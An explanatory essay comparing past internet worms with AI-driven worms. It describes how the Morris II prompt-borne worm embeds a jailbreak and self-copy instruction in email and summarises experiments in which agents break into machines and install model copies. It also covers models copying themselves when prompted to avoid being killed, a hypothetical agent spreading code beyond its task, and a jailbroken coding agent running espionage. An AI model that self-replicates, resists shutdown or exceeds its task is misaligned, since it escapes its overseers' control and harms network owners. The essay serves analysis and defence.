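# What past internet worms teach about responding to an AI-driven worm

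## What a worm is, and three things called an AI worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person having to run each copy. The Morris worm of November 1988 was the first to spread widely across the Internet. The hurried responses to it and later worms produced much of today's computer security, including emergency response teams, routine software updates, prosecutions for computer crime, and governments publicly blaming other governments. Since 2024 researchers have been building worms that depend on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Whether the old responses would work on these worms is an open question, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "AI worm", which has at least three meanings.

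### Basic terms

A worm needs a way into a machine, such as a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the maker's correction, which protects a machine only once someone installs it. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that became public in July 2002, after Microsoft had released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer still infected at least 75,000 machines when it appeared six months later, on 25 January 2003. The whole worm, including the exploit, took up 376 bytes, about as many characters as a short paragraph.

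A virus, strictly defined, attaches itself to a file or program and spreads when somebody opens it. The line between viruses and worms is not always clear. Most people call ILOVEYOU a worm because it mailed itself onward, but it also relied on recipients opening an attachment, and Bassill's *Worm propagation modelling, with arithmetic* includes the share who do so when calculating its speed. A botnet is a group of infected machines that take orders from one controller. A worm can build a botnet, but many botnets grow by other means. A worm's payload is whatever it does besides spreading. Slammer had no payload, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and knocked out cash machines.

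Ten outbreaks matter most for the history of the responses:

| Outbreak | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | November 1988 | Spread among Unix machines on the early Internet and slowed many of them to a halt |
| ILOVEYOU | May 2000 | Mailed itself to a victim's contacts once the victim opened an attachment |
| Code Red | July 2001 | Infected more than 359,000 machines in a day through a flaw in Microsoft's web server |
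| Slammer | January 2003 | Reached over 90% of its targets within ten minutes |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Entered Windows PCs with no action by the user and made them restart again and again |
| Witty | March 2004 | Attacked security software and damaged the victims' disks |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Joined millions of Windows machines into a botnet |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | Encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service |
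| NotPetya | June 2017 | Caused over $10 billion in damage worldwide |
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Stole software developers' credentials and used them to plant itself in more code packages |

### How fast a worm spreads

After Code Red, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, borrowed an equation from the study of epidemics and fitted it to the outbreak:

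di/dt = K · i · (1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1 (the paper writes a), and t is time in hours. The term di/dt is how fast that fraction grows. K is the number of new machines that one infected machine finds and takes over per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The term 1 − i is the fraction still clean.

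The equation comes from simple counting. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines. At some moment N·i of them carry the worm. Each would take over K more in an hour if all the others were clean, but some already have the worm, so the real figure is K·(1 − i). Multiply, and the worm gains N·i·K·(1 − i) machines per hour. Divide by N to get the growth of the fraction, and N drops out. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve,

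i = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which the worm holds half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T the growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K. Well after T the curve flattens, because the worm keeps hitting machines it already has.

The number of vulnerable machines affects a worm's speed through K, because a worm that tries addresses at random hits vulnerable machines more often when they are common. Code Red provided a natural experiment. On 19 July 2001, the best fit was K = 1.8 per hour. The worm switched itself off at midnight that night and restarted on 1 August, when K was about 0.7. Its code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable systems in between.

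Doubling times are easier to think with than K. Twenty doublings turn one infection into 2^20, or 1,048,576. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, according to Moore and colleagues, and at that pace twenty doublings take 170 seconds. They put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, so twenty doublings would take about twelve hours and twenty minutes. (The earlier fit of K = 1.8 implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes, and so a total of just under eight hours. The published figures disagree, but both give a total in hours.) A worm that doubled only every two days would need forty days. The two-day figure is a guess at the pace of a program that has to study each target before it attacks.

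These times allow very different responses. Nobody can convene a call in 170 seconds. Twelve hours is enough for an emergency team to wake people up and for network operators to start blocking traffic. Forty days leaves time for a patch and perhaps a court order, if someone has noticed the worm. A slow worm is easy to miss because after twenty of those forty days it would be on only 1,024 machines. Staniford and colleagues worried about this and argued that a worm spreading quietly inside normal traffic could take control of ten million machines. A worm could also spread much faster than Slammer. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* cites a 2004 simulation in which a worm with a ready-made list of targets reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

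The model is a first approximation. It assumes that nobody patches or unplugs anything during the outbreak, that all infected machines attack equally fast, that they choose targets at random, and that infections are permanent. It also ignores network capacity. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, it predicts that Slammer would spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in under three minutes, but the measured figure is "within ten" minutes. By about the third minute, the copies were together sending 55 million probes a second, the links were full, and new copies had to compete with old ones for bandwidth.

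Growth also stops being exponential when a worm runs short of machines it can reach. Firewalls hide machines from a worm outside, and Staniford and colleagues left private networks out of their calculation. Small networks leave little room for exponential growth. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested their AI-driven worm on 33 machines, enough for about five doublings. Copying alone does not guarantee exponential growth either. The first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, grew linearly and never spread far because a programming mistake made every copy try the same sequence of addresses.

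The equation is useful for judging responses because each technical response changes some part of it. Patching lowers K by shrinking the pool of targets. Blocking traffic lowers K directly, and cleaning up machines removes infections that the equation assumes are permanent. Criminal law and the public naming of culprits are not in the equation, and if they work, they do so by influencing whoever is deciding whether to start a worm.

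### Text that spreads

The oldest of the three meanings of "AI worm" is the prompt-borne worm, text that makes an AI assistant repeat it to other assistants. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988.

Morris II targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. Such an assistant stores incoming messages in a database. To write a reply, it retrieves the most relevant stored messages and gives them to the language model along with the user's request. The attacker only has to send an email that combines a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), an instruction to repeat the whole text in whatever the model writes next, and an instruction to do some harm, such as collecting private details from other messages. The assistant stores this email and later retrieves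 it as background for a reply. The model follows the instructions, and the reply carries the text to another assistant, which stores it in turn. The attacker doesn't break into any computer, and every program involved runs as designed.

The team ran all this in a laboratory, on an assistant they had written themselves and a public archive of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails that the model generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a revised version of *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Over a chain of twenty hops, the text copied itself and did its harm nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected client compromises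 twenty new ones within one to three days. That is a doubling time of between five and seventeen hours, slower than Code Red but faster than the assumed two days. All of these numbers come from test set-ups rather than from a worm loose on public email systems, and they establish that such a worm is feasible.

Cohen and colleagues also proposed a defensive filter that compares the model's input with its output and raises an alarm when the two are suspiciously alike. In their tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary traffic. That is a good result for a prototype, but an office that sends ten thousand messages a day would get up to 150 false alarms daily.

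*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) places the worm in a larger class called promptware, meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Nassi of the Morris II team contributed to the paper. It divides a promptware attack into seven stages: getting the text in front of the model, jailbreaking, reconnaissance, persisting in memory, taking remote orders, moving to other systems, and doing the final harm. Of the 36 incidents and studies it reviews, dating from February 2023 to January 2026, at least 21 covered four or more stages. None of the 2023 cases persisted or moved to another system. Morris II, in March 2024, was the first to cover five stages. Self-copying matters in this scheme because it lets one attack reach many victims instead of one.

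Promptware works because language models cannot reliably tell an instruction from a trusted person apart from other text in their input. This cause matters most for the response because no single patch can remove it. A coding error in a database server can be fixed, and installing the fix on a machine closes that hole. The weakness behind promptware is a general property of how current models read, so defenders can only layer measures that make each stage of an attack harder.

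The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a system it uses to attack its own models during development, had produced what the company called self-replicating prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, adds that the discovery came in June and that the vulnerable models included GPT-5.5. In the simplest case, an assistant quoted an entire email in its reply because the email told it to, supposedly so that a scheduling system could index the message.

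An AI worm may not need to copy itself word for word. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion among AI agents (language models connected to tools, such as a command line, that let them act over many steps). They put six coding agents on a shared project, gave one of them a belief and the urge to pass it on, and checked afterwards which of the others had written the belief into their own memory files. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more easily than a doctrine of AI supremacy, which took hold in Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A one-paragraph warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. *Mind Viruses* calls the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair given how well the warning worked.

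### Programs that spread, with and without orders

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a different kind of AI worm, which takes over computers, as Code Red did, and uses a language model to decide how to attack each one. It is an AI-driven worm, and also an operator-launched one because a person set it to spread. Guan and colleagues contrast the "encoded logic" of earlier worms with the "generated logic" of theirs. WannaCry and NotPetya carried a fixed set of attacks, and patching against those attacks was enough to interrupt them. A worm that works out its attacks as it spreads has no fixed set to patch against. In the spread model, N becomes the number of machines with any flaw the language model can find and use, rather than the number with one particular flaw, so fixing one flaw reduces N much less. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect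 smart devices* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have warned of something similar for household devices.

The remaining meaning is uninstructed spread, in which an AI agent copies itself, or releases self-copying code, without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also distinguishes worms that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. The two are easily confused because they need much the same technical ability, but the evidence for them differs. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the skills involved rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, yet the institute reported no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations during that period. When agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, something in the situation has usually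 prompted them.

According to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 of them copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Whether that copying counts as "uninstructed" is debatable. Nobody told the models to replicate, but the researchers did tell them to survive, and making a copy is an obvious way for a program to do that. The result is decent evidence about what models will do in pursuit of a goal, but weak evidence about what they do when left alone.

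### A hard case

Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a large calculation by morning, and the agent runs short of computing power. It writes a small program that copies itself onto every machine it can reach and runs a piece of the calculation on each. By morning the program is on the networks of three other companies. In a loose sense a person launched the program, because somebody gave the agent an order, but that order was only to do the calculation.

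This is best read as uninstructed spread, because nobody asked for the spreading and the agent chose that method itself. If the instruction had been to install an update on every machine in the building by whatever method works, a self-copying installer would be a crude form of instructed spread, at least until it left the building. No definition will settle some of the cases in between, and these will become more common as people give agents more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mechanism that could lead to uninstructed spread, based on the company's experience with a model it had trained for long tasks. Persistence lets such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

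The "nobody" in "Nobody told it to" also has to include strangers. If the agent had picked up the idea from a poisoned web page, the instruction would have come from an attacker, and the case would belong with Morris II. The two cases would look identical from outside, and only a record of what the agent read before it acted could distinguish them.

This doesn't matter to the engineer blocking traffic that night, but it matters a great deal to a prosecutor, who needs a person with criminal intent, and to the developer, who has to work out whether the model will do it again.

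### The alignment dimension, and what it means to carry over

The developer's problem is the alignment dimension, which covers whether a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and what in its training or instructions caused this. This problem hardly arose with earlier worms, because fixed code does what its author wrote, mistakes included. Analysts went through Slammer instruction by instruction and found two errors in how it generated random addresses, which explained why some copies never probed certain parts of the Internet. Staniford and colleagues noted that the full workings of Nimda, a worm of September 2001, were still unknown when they wrote, but in principle they could be found in its code. A language model's parameters contain no comparable list of what it will do, so developers have to infer its tendencies from tests, from its written reasoning and from how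 they trained it.

The dimension matters to a different degree in each of the three kinds of AI worm. When a person launches the worm, the aim is that person's, and the remaining question is why the model went along with it. With prompt-borne worms, the problem is mostly that the model trusts instructions it shouldn't. In uninstructed spread, the aim itself needs explaining, and responding only at the network level won't explain it. OpenAI's technical report on a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sets out a plan with four parts: containment, monitoring, incident response and alignment. The first three would be familiar to people who fought Code Red, and alignment is the addition.

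A past response to worms will work against an AI-driven worm if what it acted on is still there. Patching worked because every copy of a worm needed the same few holes, and prosecution needs a defendant who meant to do something. A response can easily work against one kind of AI worm and fail against another, so each kind has to be considered separately. A response can also work only partly. In the hard case, wiping the infected machines would end the outbreak, just as it would have in 2001, but the model that wrote the program would be unchanged and other customers would still be using it.

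## What experiments show about AI-driven worms

An AI-driven worm has to break into a machine, install a working copy of itself there, and find computing power for its language model. Three teams tested these abilities in 2026. Researchers at the University of Toronto focused on breaking in, Palisade Research (a Berkeley AI safety group) on copying, and Anthropic on whether cheap household devices could supply the computing power. Each team made the rest of the job easier than it would be in practice, so the headline numbers need some explanation.

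### Breaking in

The Toronto team, Guan and colleagues, built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. The network included servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one weakness planted by the team. Some weaknesses were well-known flaws, including the one WannaCry and NotPetya used, and others came from ordinary carelessness, such as default passwords. The worm started from a single machine and used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. The team did 15 runs, each lasting seven days with no human help.

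On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines and put a working copy of itself on 20.4. In the longest chains, each copy launched the next for seven generations. The team reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but they calculated this by dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm correctly identified. It took over 70% of all the machines.

Most individual attempts failed. Over the 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts. It found the right weakness in 785 of them, gained administrator rights in 346 and installed a working copy in 306. The team's reported success rate of 44% is 346 out of 785, so it excludes the attempts in which the worm did not find the right weakness. Of all attempts, 36% ended in a takeover and 32% in a new copy. When the worm found the right weakness but still failed, the reason in about two-thirds of cases was faulty attack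 code, which better models will probably write less often.

The worm succeeded in only 32% of its attempts but still compromised most of the network, because it kept trying. After one copy gave up on a machine, another could attack it later with different reasoning. If attempts were independent, five of them would succeed at least once 85% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a machine that is hard to compromise stays hard. Defenders could look for the failed attempts, since a worm with this success rate leaves about two for every success.

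The worm took about five days to reach half the network. The growth equation for earlier worms predicts acceleration at the start, but Guan and colleagues saw roughly linear growth that then slowed as the worm ran out of easily infected machines, so the curve does not give a reliable doubling time. A real worm may also take longer than five days, because it would begin with only the chips it had captured. In the experiments, all copies of the worm drew on a shared pool of chips so that the team could run several experiments at once on 30 GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up its language model on a captured GPU machine and started a new copy there in 22 of 32 attempts.

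Language model queries slow the worm down. Each target takes hundreds of them, for scouting, planning and writing the attack. The team expects the time to shrink as chips and models improve, so the five-day figure reflects mid-2026 hardware and a 2025 model.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on them. This result is most relevant to the patch window, the time between a flaw becoming known and its fix being installed on a given machine. A patch for the flaw WannaCry used was available for months before that worm appeared, but Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm could start using a new flaw within days of publication. For two of the three flaws, however, the team had given the worm publicly available exploit instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. This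 is good evidence that a small model can adapt fresh public instructions to a particular machine, but weaker evidence that it could develop an attack from the announcement of a flaw alone.

The worm also relied on more ready-made code than the phrase "generated logic" suggests. The model kept making errors when it had to install copies by itself, so the team wrote tools for that stage. With these tools, 88% of takeovers led to a working copy. A small model did so well here because of the software around it, called a harness. Guan and colleagues think earlier evaluations wrongly rated such models as no serious threat because they used much simpler harnesses. Defenders could in principle recognise the worm by its fixed code, as they did with older worms, but it sometimes rewrote parts of its own code after a failure. The researchers therefore checked every machine directly instead of trusting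 the worm's logs.

The experiment's largest limits concern its network. Every machine had a usable weakness and could reach every other machine (a "flat" network), and there was no antivirus, active firewall or intrusion detection. The worm made about 3.1 attempts for each new copy. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on the machines without one as on the others, it would need roughly 31 attempts per copy, and what took five days would take fifty. A smarter worm might give up on secure machines sooner, and a monitored network might stop it long before the fifty days were up. Guan and colleagues attribute these limits to the maturity of their prototype, and they are right that the limits don't rule out such worms. But an emergency team needs to know how fast a worm would move through a real company, and nobody can work that out from this experiment.

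### Copying

Palisade's experiments, by contrast, made the break-in easy and left the copying entirely to the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes how the researchers gave an agent the address of a second machine and told it to attack. That machine ran a web application with a single simple flaw, and the application contained login details for the machine itself. The agent then had to transfer a language model and its harness, get everything running, and check that the copy answered questions. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered.

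| Model | What it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |
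| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the learned values that make it up. GPT and Claude run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own parameters, so in these tests they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one, which matters for a worm that a person launches, but it is not evidence that Claude can copy itself.

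These success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. When those runs are included, Qwen3.5-122B's rate drops from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. The higher figures are more realistic for a worm launched by an operator, who can reword the request until the model complies. The Palisade team found that rewording often worked. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% in the third round.

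Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. With 47 runs, a measured 19% is compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 33%, and the range for Qwen3.6-27B is about 22% to 48%, so it isn't clear that the smaller Qwen is better than the larger one. The jump from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, is far too large to be due to chance.

That jump came mainly from better system administration rather than better hacking. All three versions of Opus got full control of the target in nearly every run. Opus 4 then usually failed to transfer the model files, while Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but couldn't get the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 mostly managed both. Developers want their models to be good at system administration, so they are unlikely to train this skill away.

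The breakdown by steps also explains why success can rise so suddenly. Among Qwen3.5-122B's runs that had passed the previous step, the proportions that passed the next were 96%, 76%, 91%, 97%, 50%, 80% and 75%, followed by two steps that never failed. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 19%. The 50% step required the agent to start a second agent to do the copying. Fixing that step alone would double the overall rate. A model can therefore look harmless in a test of a whole long task even if it is decent at every part.

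A worm's copies must also be able to copy themselves. The team tested this by letting a successful copy attack a second target, and then letting a copy of that copy attack a third. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time on the second target and 6% on the third. Combined with the 19% success rate on the first, this gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three stages with one try at each. The researchers saved each successful copy and restarted it as often as they liked. A real worm could also retry, as the Toronto one did, if nobody noticed the failures.

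In a separate demonstration, the team started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was one successful chain, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It took much less time than Toronto's five days largely because each next target's address was arranged in advance, so Palisade's agents did not have to look for targets or work out which machines were worth attacking.

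In both projects the researchers told the agents to spread, so the results measure the agents' ability to spread. They are not evidence of whether an agent would start copying itself without instructions.

### Televisions and ovens

Both projects also used expensive chips. Toronto's model needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and so did Palisade's smaller models as tested. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most with enough memory for their model. A worm can use only those on machines it can reach and break into. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says finding such machines is likely to be the main bottleneck for spread in the wild.

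A worm that could run on household gadgets would avoid this bottleneck. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of this idea. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware Anthropic tried. In another experiment, the researchers ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many individual replication steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them, which is another instance of the multiplication problem.

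GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese open-weight model, completed the whole sequence, as did more capable models. However, Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that these simplified tests left out some security steps. The task was therefore easier than breaking into a television box in somebody's home.

Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026, and that small models that copy themselves "may be possible soon after". Most of the news coverage repeated the phrase "months away", which comes from this projection. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. At five days per doubling, going from one device to a million would take a hundred days. They also expect it to be hard to shut down, because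 it would have no central controller to switch off.

As of early December 2026, the forecast still has a few weeks to come true. Part of it arguably came true before it was made. In Palisade's experiment in May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter threshold, broke into servers and copied itself from start to finish. It ran on a data-centre chip and attacked easy targets. The forecast's combination of a small model with cheap and varied devices is still open.

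Critics quoted by The Dispute Index object that the experiments were simplified and that self-replication never took place, because the model in charge ran on other hardware. This description of the experiments seems right, and it does not contradict Zhou and Freeman, who write only that small models may be months away from the ability. The disagreement is over the extrapolation, and Palisade's results give the forecast some support. The share of runs that got full control of the target rose from 36% with Qwen3.5-35B to 81% with its successor of the same size, and working copies went from none to 13%. The forecast assumes this kind of improvement, although one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

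Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Ordinary botnets have used home routers and cameras for years, because the owners of these devices rarely update them and seldom notice an infection. Unlike these botnets, an AI-driven worm would be able to figure out devices its author had never seen. The variety of cheap devices gave some protection against older malware, which needed separate code for each type. The result on 8 of 9 hardware types suggests that this protection is weakening, at least for getting the software to run.

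### What the sceptics say

Reactions to these experiments have varied. After the Toronto paper, Clark (2026) announced in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467* that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts saw no reason to panic.

One criticism is that the targets were too easy to break into. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly considers the research valuable but expects much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. The Palisade team concedes most of this. Its targets had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and real web applications rarely hold the login details of the machine they run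 on. The team responds that its contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research shows models getting better at break-ins. Toronto's more varied network partly addresses the criticism, but O'Reilly's point about monitoring remains unanswered because nobody was monitoring that network either.

Another objection, raised by the experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would attract attention. Slammer was 376 bytes, while the files of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, over 300 million times as much. One of these experts, Watkins, adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself now because it needs too much hardware. That may well be true, but none of the three projects involved copying a model of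 that class.

Palisade's researchers reply that detection is possible but hard in practice. Their agents transferred the files in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no single pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI also move large models around routinely. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that the researchers cite.

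The comparison with ten days is weaker than it looks, because that median includes quiet intrusions, and a machine that suddenly sends out 119 gigabytes is easier to notice. A large model transfer may look normal at an AI company but would look very odd at a dental practice. The Toronto design is a better answer to the size objection, because it sent the language model only to machines with a GPU. The others, 28 of the 33, carried a much smaller program that sent its queries to a machine with a GPU. Small models weaken the objection further. At one byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 9 gigabytes, about as much as a couple of high-definition films. So a check for huge file transfers would catch some AI-driven worms today and probably fewer each year.

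The strongest objection for the near future seems to be that attackers have cheaper options. Watkins worries less about AI systems roaming the internet than about what human attackers will do with AI. To hack chosen victims with AI, a criminal can rent a model or run an open-weight one on a rented chip for a dollar or two an hour. Worms with fixed code also still work, as Shai-Hulud showed in 2025.

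Guan and colleagues reply that a worm demands less of an attacker than directing an AI agent does. Someone directing an agent has to supply computing power and attention for every attack, whereas the paper's worm runs on its victims' hardware, so further infections require nothing more from the attacker. The worm also tailors its attack to each machine, and no AI company can cut it off by closing an account. This is a good reason to expect that somebody will eventually build such a worm, though not as good a reason to expect one soon, because most criminals want money from particular victims and already have ways of getting it. The argument applies more strongly to someone who wants the widest possible damage or expects to lose access to commercial models.

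### Outside the laboratory

Attackers' behaviour so far fits the sceptics' expectations fairly well. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Guan and colleagues, the attackers got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ignore its restrictions, and it then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. The agent did the scouting, wrote attack code, collected passwords and extracted data, which is nearly all an AI-driven worm has to do apart from copying itself. The attackers had little need for self-copying because they could start the agent again. Anthropic was able to discover the campaign because they used its commercial service, and it could not have done so if they had run an open-weight model on stolen machines.

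In October 2026 an AI agent hijacked language models that their owners had left exposed on the internet, for the purpose of mining cryptocurrency. Using other people's AI hardware is one of the things that the Toronto worm does, so the case shows that this part of the design already has a commercial motive behind it. Theft of computing alone does not make a worm, however. (Agents that attacked real systems without instructions belong to a different category, and a later section deals with them.)

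### What to publish

A team that has built a working worm has to decide how much to disclose. The accepted practice for an ordinary software flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This practice doesn't fit an AI-driven worm, which depends on thousands of unpatched flaws and on models that anyone can download, so no single vendor could fix the problem.

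Guan and colleagues dealt with this by publishing their results but removing parts of the harness's design, and descriptions of most of its tools, from the public version of the paper. They also restricted access to the code and experimental data. Before release, they informed several Canadian government bodies and consulted their university, which is setting up a procedure for vetted researchers to request access. They deliberately built the worm without any ability to hide its traces. They plan to release the test network, which is useful to defenders and doesn't contain the worm, when the paper is formally published. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports the researchers' justification that the prototype could help the world prepare.

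A month earlier, Palisade did nearly the opposite, putting its test set-up, prompts, scripts and run records online. Outsiders can therefore check its numbers, but not yet Toronto's. Palisade had used general-purpose harnesses that were already public and targets that it had made up, so its release gave criminals less to work with. That makes the two decisions less inconsistent than they appear. Still, each team used its own judgement about what to release, with no shared standard to follow.

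Guan and colleagues propose that the field agree on common criteria for what to leave out of papers and on ways to share sensitive material with vetted researchers. They suggest learning from biology, which has a longer history of reviewing research that could help an attacker. They also want independent experts to review a laboratory's containment separately from its scientific results, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a means of shutting the experiment down. Their own experience supports this last proposal. The worm could edit any software on a machine it controlled, which would have included a safety switch in its own code, so they placed every barrier outside the virtual machines, where the worm had no access.

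The team reports that the harness, the software around the model, mattered more than the model itself, so the redactions withhold the part that is hardest to obtain. This probably gives defenders some time, but how much is uncertain. It depends on how long models need an expert-built harness to run a worm, and they rely less on the harness as they improve. Palisade's agents copied themselves using harnesses that anyone can download.

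## Emergency coordination: from the first CERT to AI incident teams

If someone releases an AI-driven worm, the first people to notice will probably be administrators who see a machine misbehaving and don't know whether anyone else has the same problem. In November 1988, administrators in that position had nobody to report to. They analyzed the Morris worm in only about a day and a half, but much of what they learned reached other sites late or never. Today's response teams grew out of an attempt to fix these problems, and some now deal with AI.

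### The night of the Morris worm

The worm started at Cornell University at about 5 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November. It got into machines through flaws in a mail program and in "finger" (a service that answers questions about a machine's users), and by guessing passwords and abusing the trust between machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reconstructs the chronology from emails and meeting records. The worm had reached Stanford by 9 pm and Berkeley by 10:04 pm, where two researchers noticed an unusual load. By 11:40 pm the Berkeley group knew two of its methods and had begun shutting off network services.

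*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes the same night at MIT. Pascal Chesnais of the Media Lab saw strange processes after 10 pm and assumed they came from a runaway local program. Colleagues killed the processes and everyone went out for dinner. Later they realised that the program was arriving by mail, and they cut the lab off. At 3:10 am Chesnais posted a notice that the lab would not exchange mail with the outside until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

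Fixes existed throughout the next day, but they were hard to distribute because the network that had to carry them was under attack.

| Time on 3 November (Eastern) | What someone found or sent | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3:34 am | Andy Sudduth of Harvard posts an anonymous warning with three precautions | Reaches MIT on Saturday |
| About 5:55 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley posts a fix for the mail program | Overloaded and disconnected sites cannot read it |
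| About 8 am | Edward Wang of Berkeley works out the finger attack | Wang's email to colleagues sits unread for over 12 hours |
| 8:18 am | Spafford, at Purdue University, forwards Bostic's fix to more than 30 administrators | Reaches the University of Maryland at 9 pm |
| About 6 pm | Two people at Purdue work out the finger attack | A mail error keeps their explanation inside Purdue |
| About 7 pm | Bill Sommerfeld of MIT recreates the finger attack and phones Berkeley | Nobody posts the finding |
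| 7:19 pm | Bostic sends fixes for both flaws | They arrive corrupted, and many sites wait until Friday |
| 7:37 pm | Tim Becker of the University of Rochester describes the finger attack | Reaches Spafford's mailing list |

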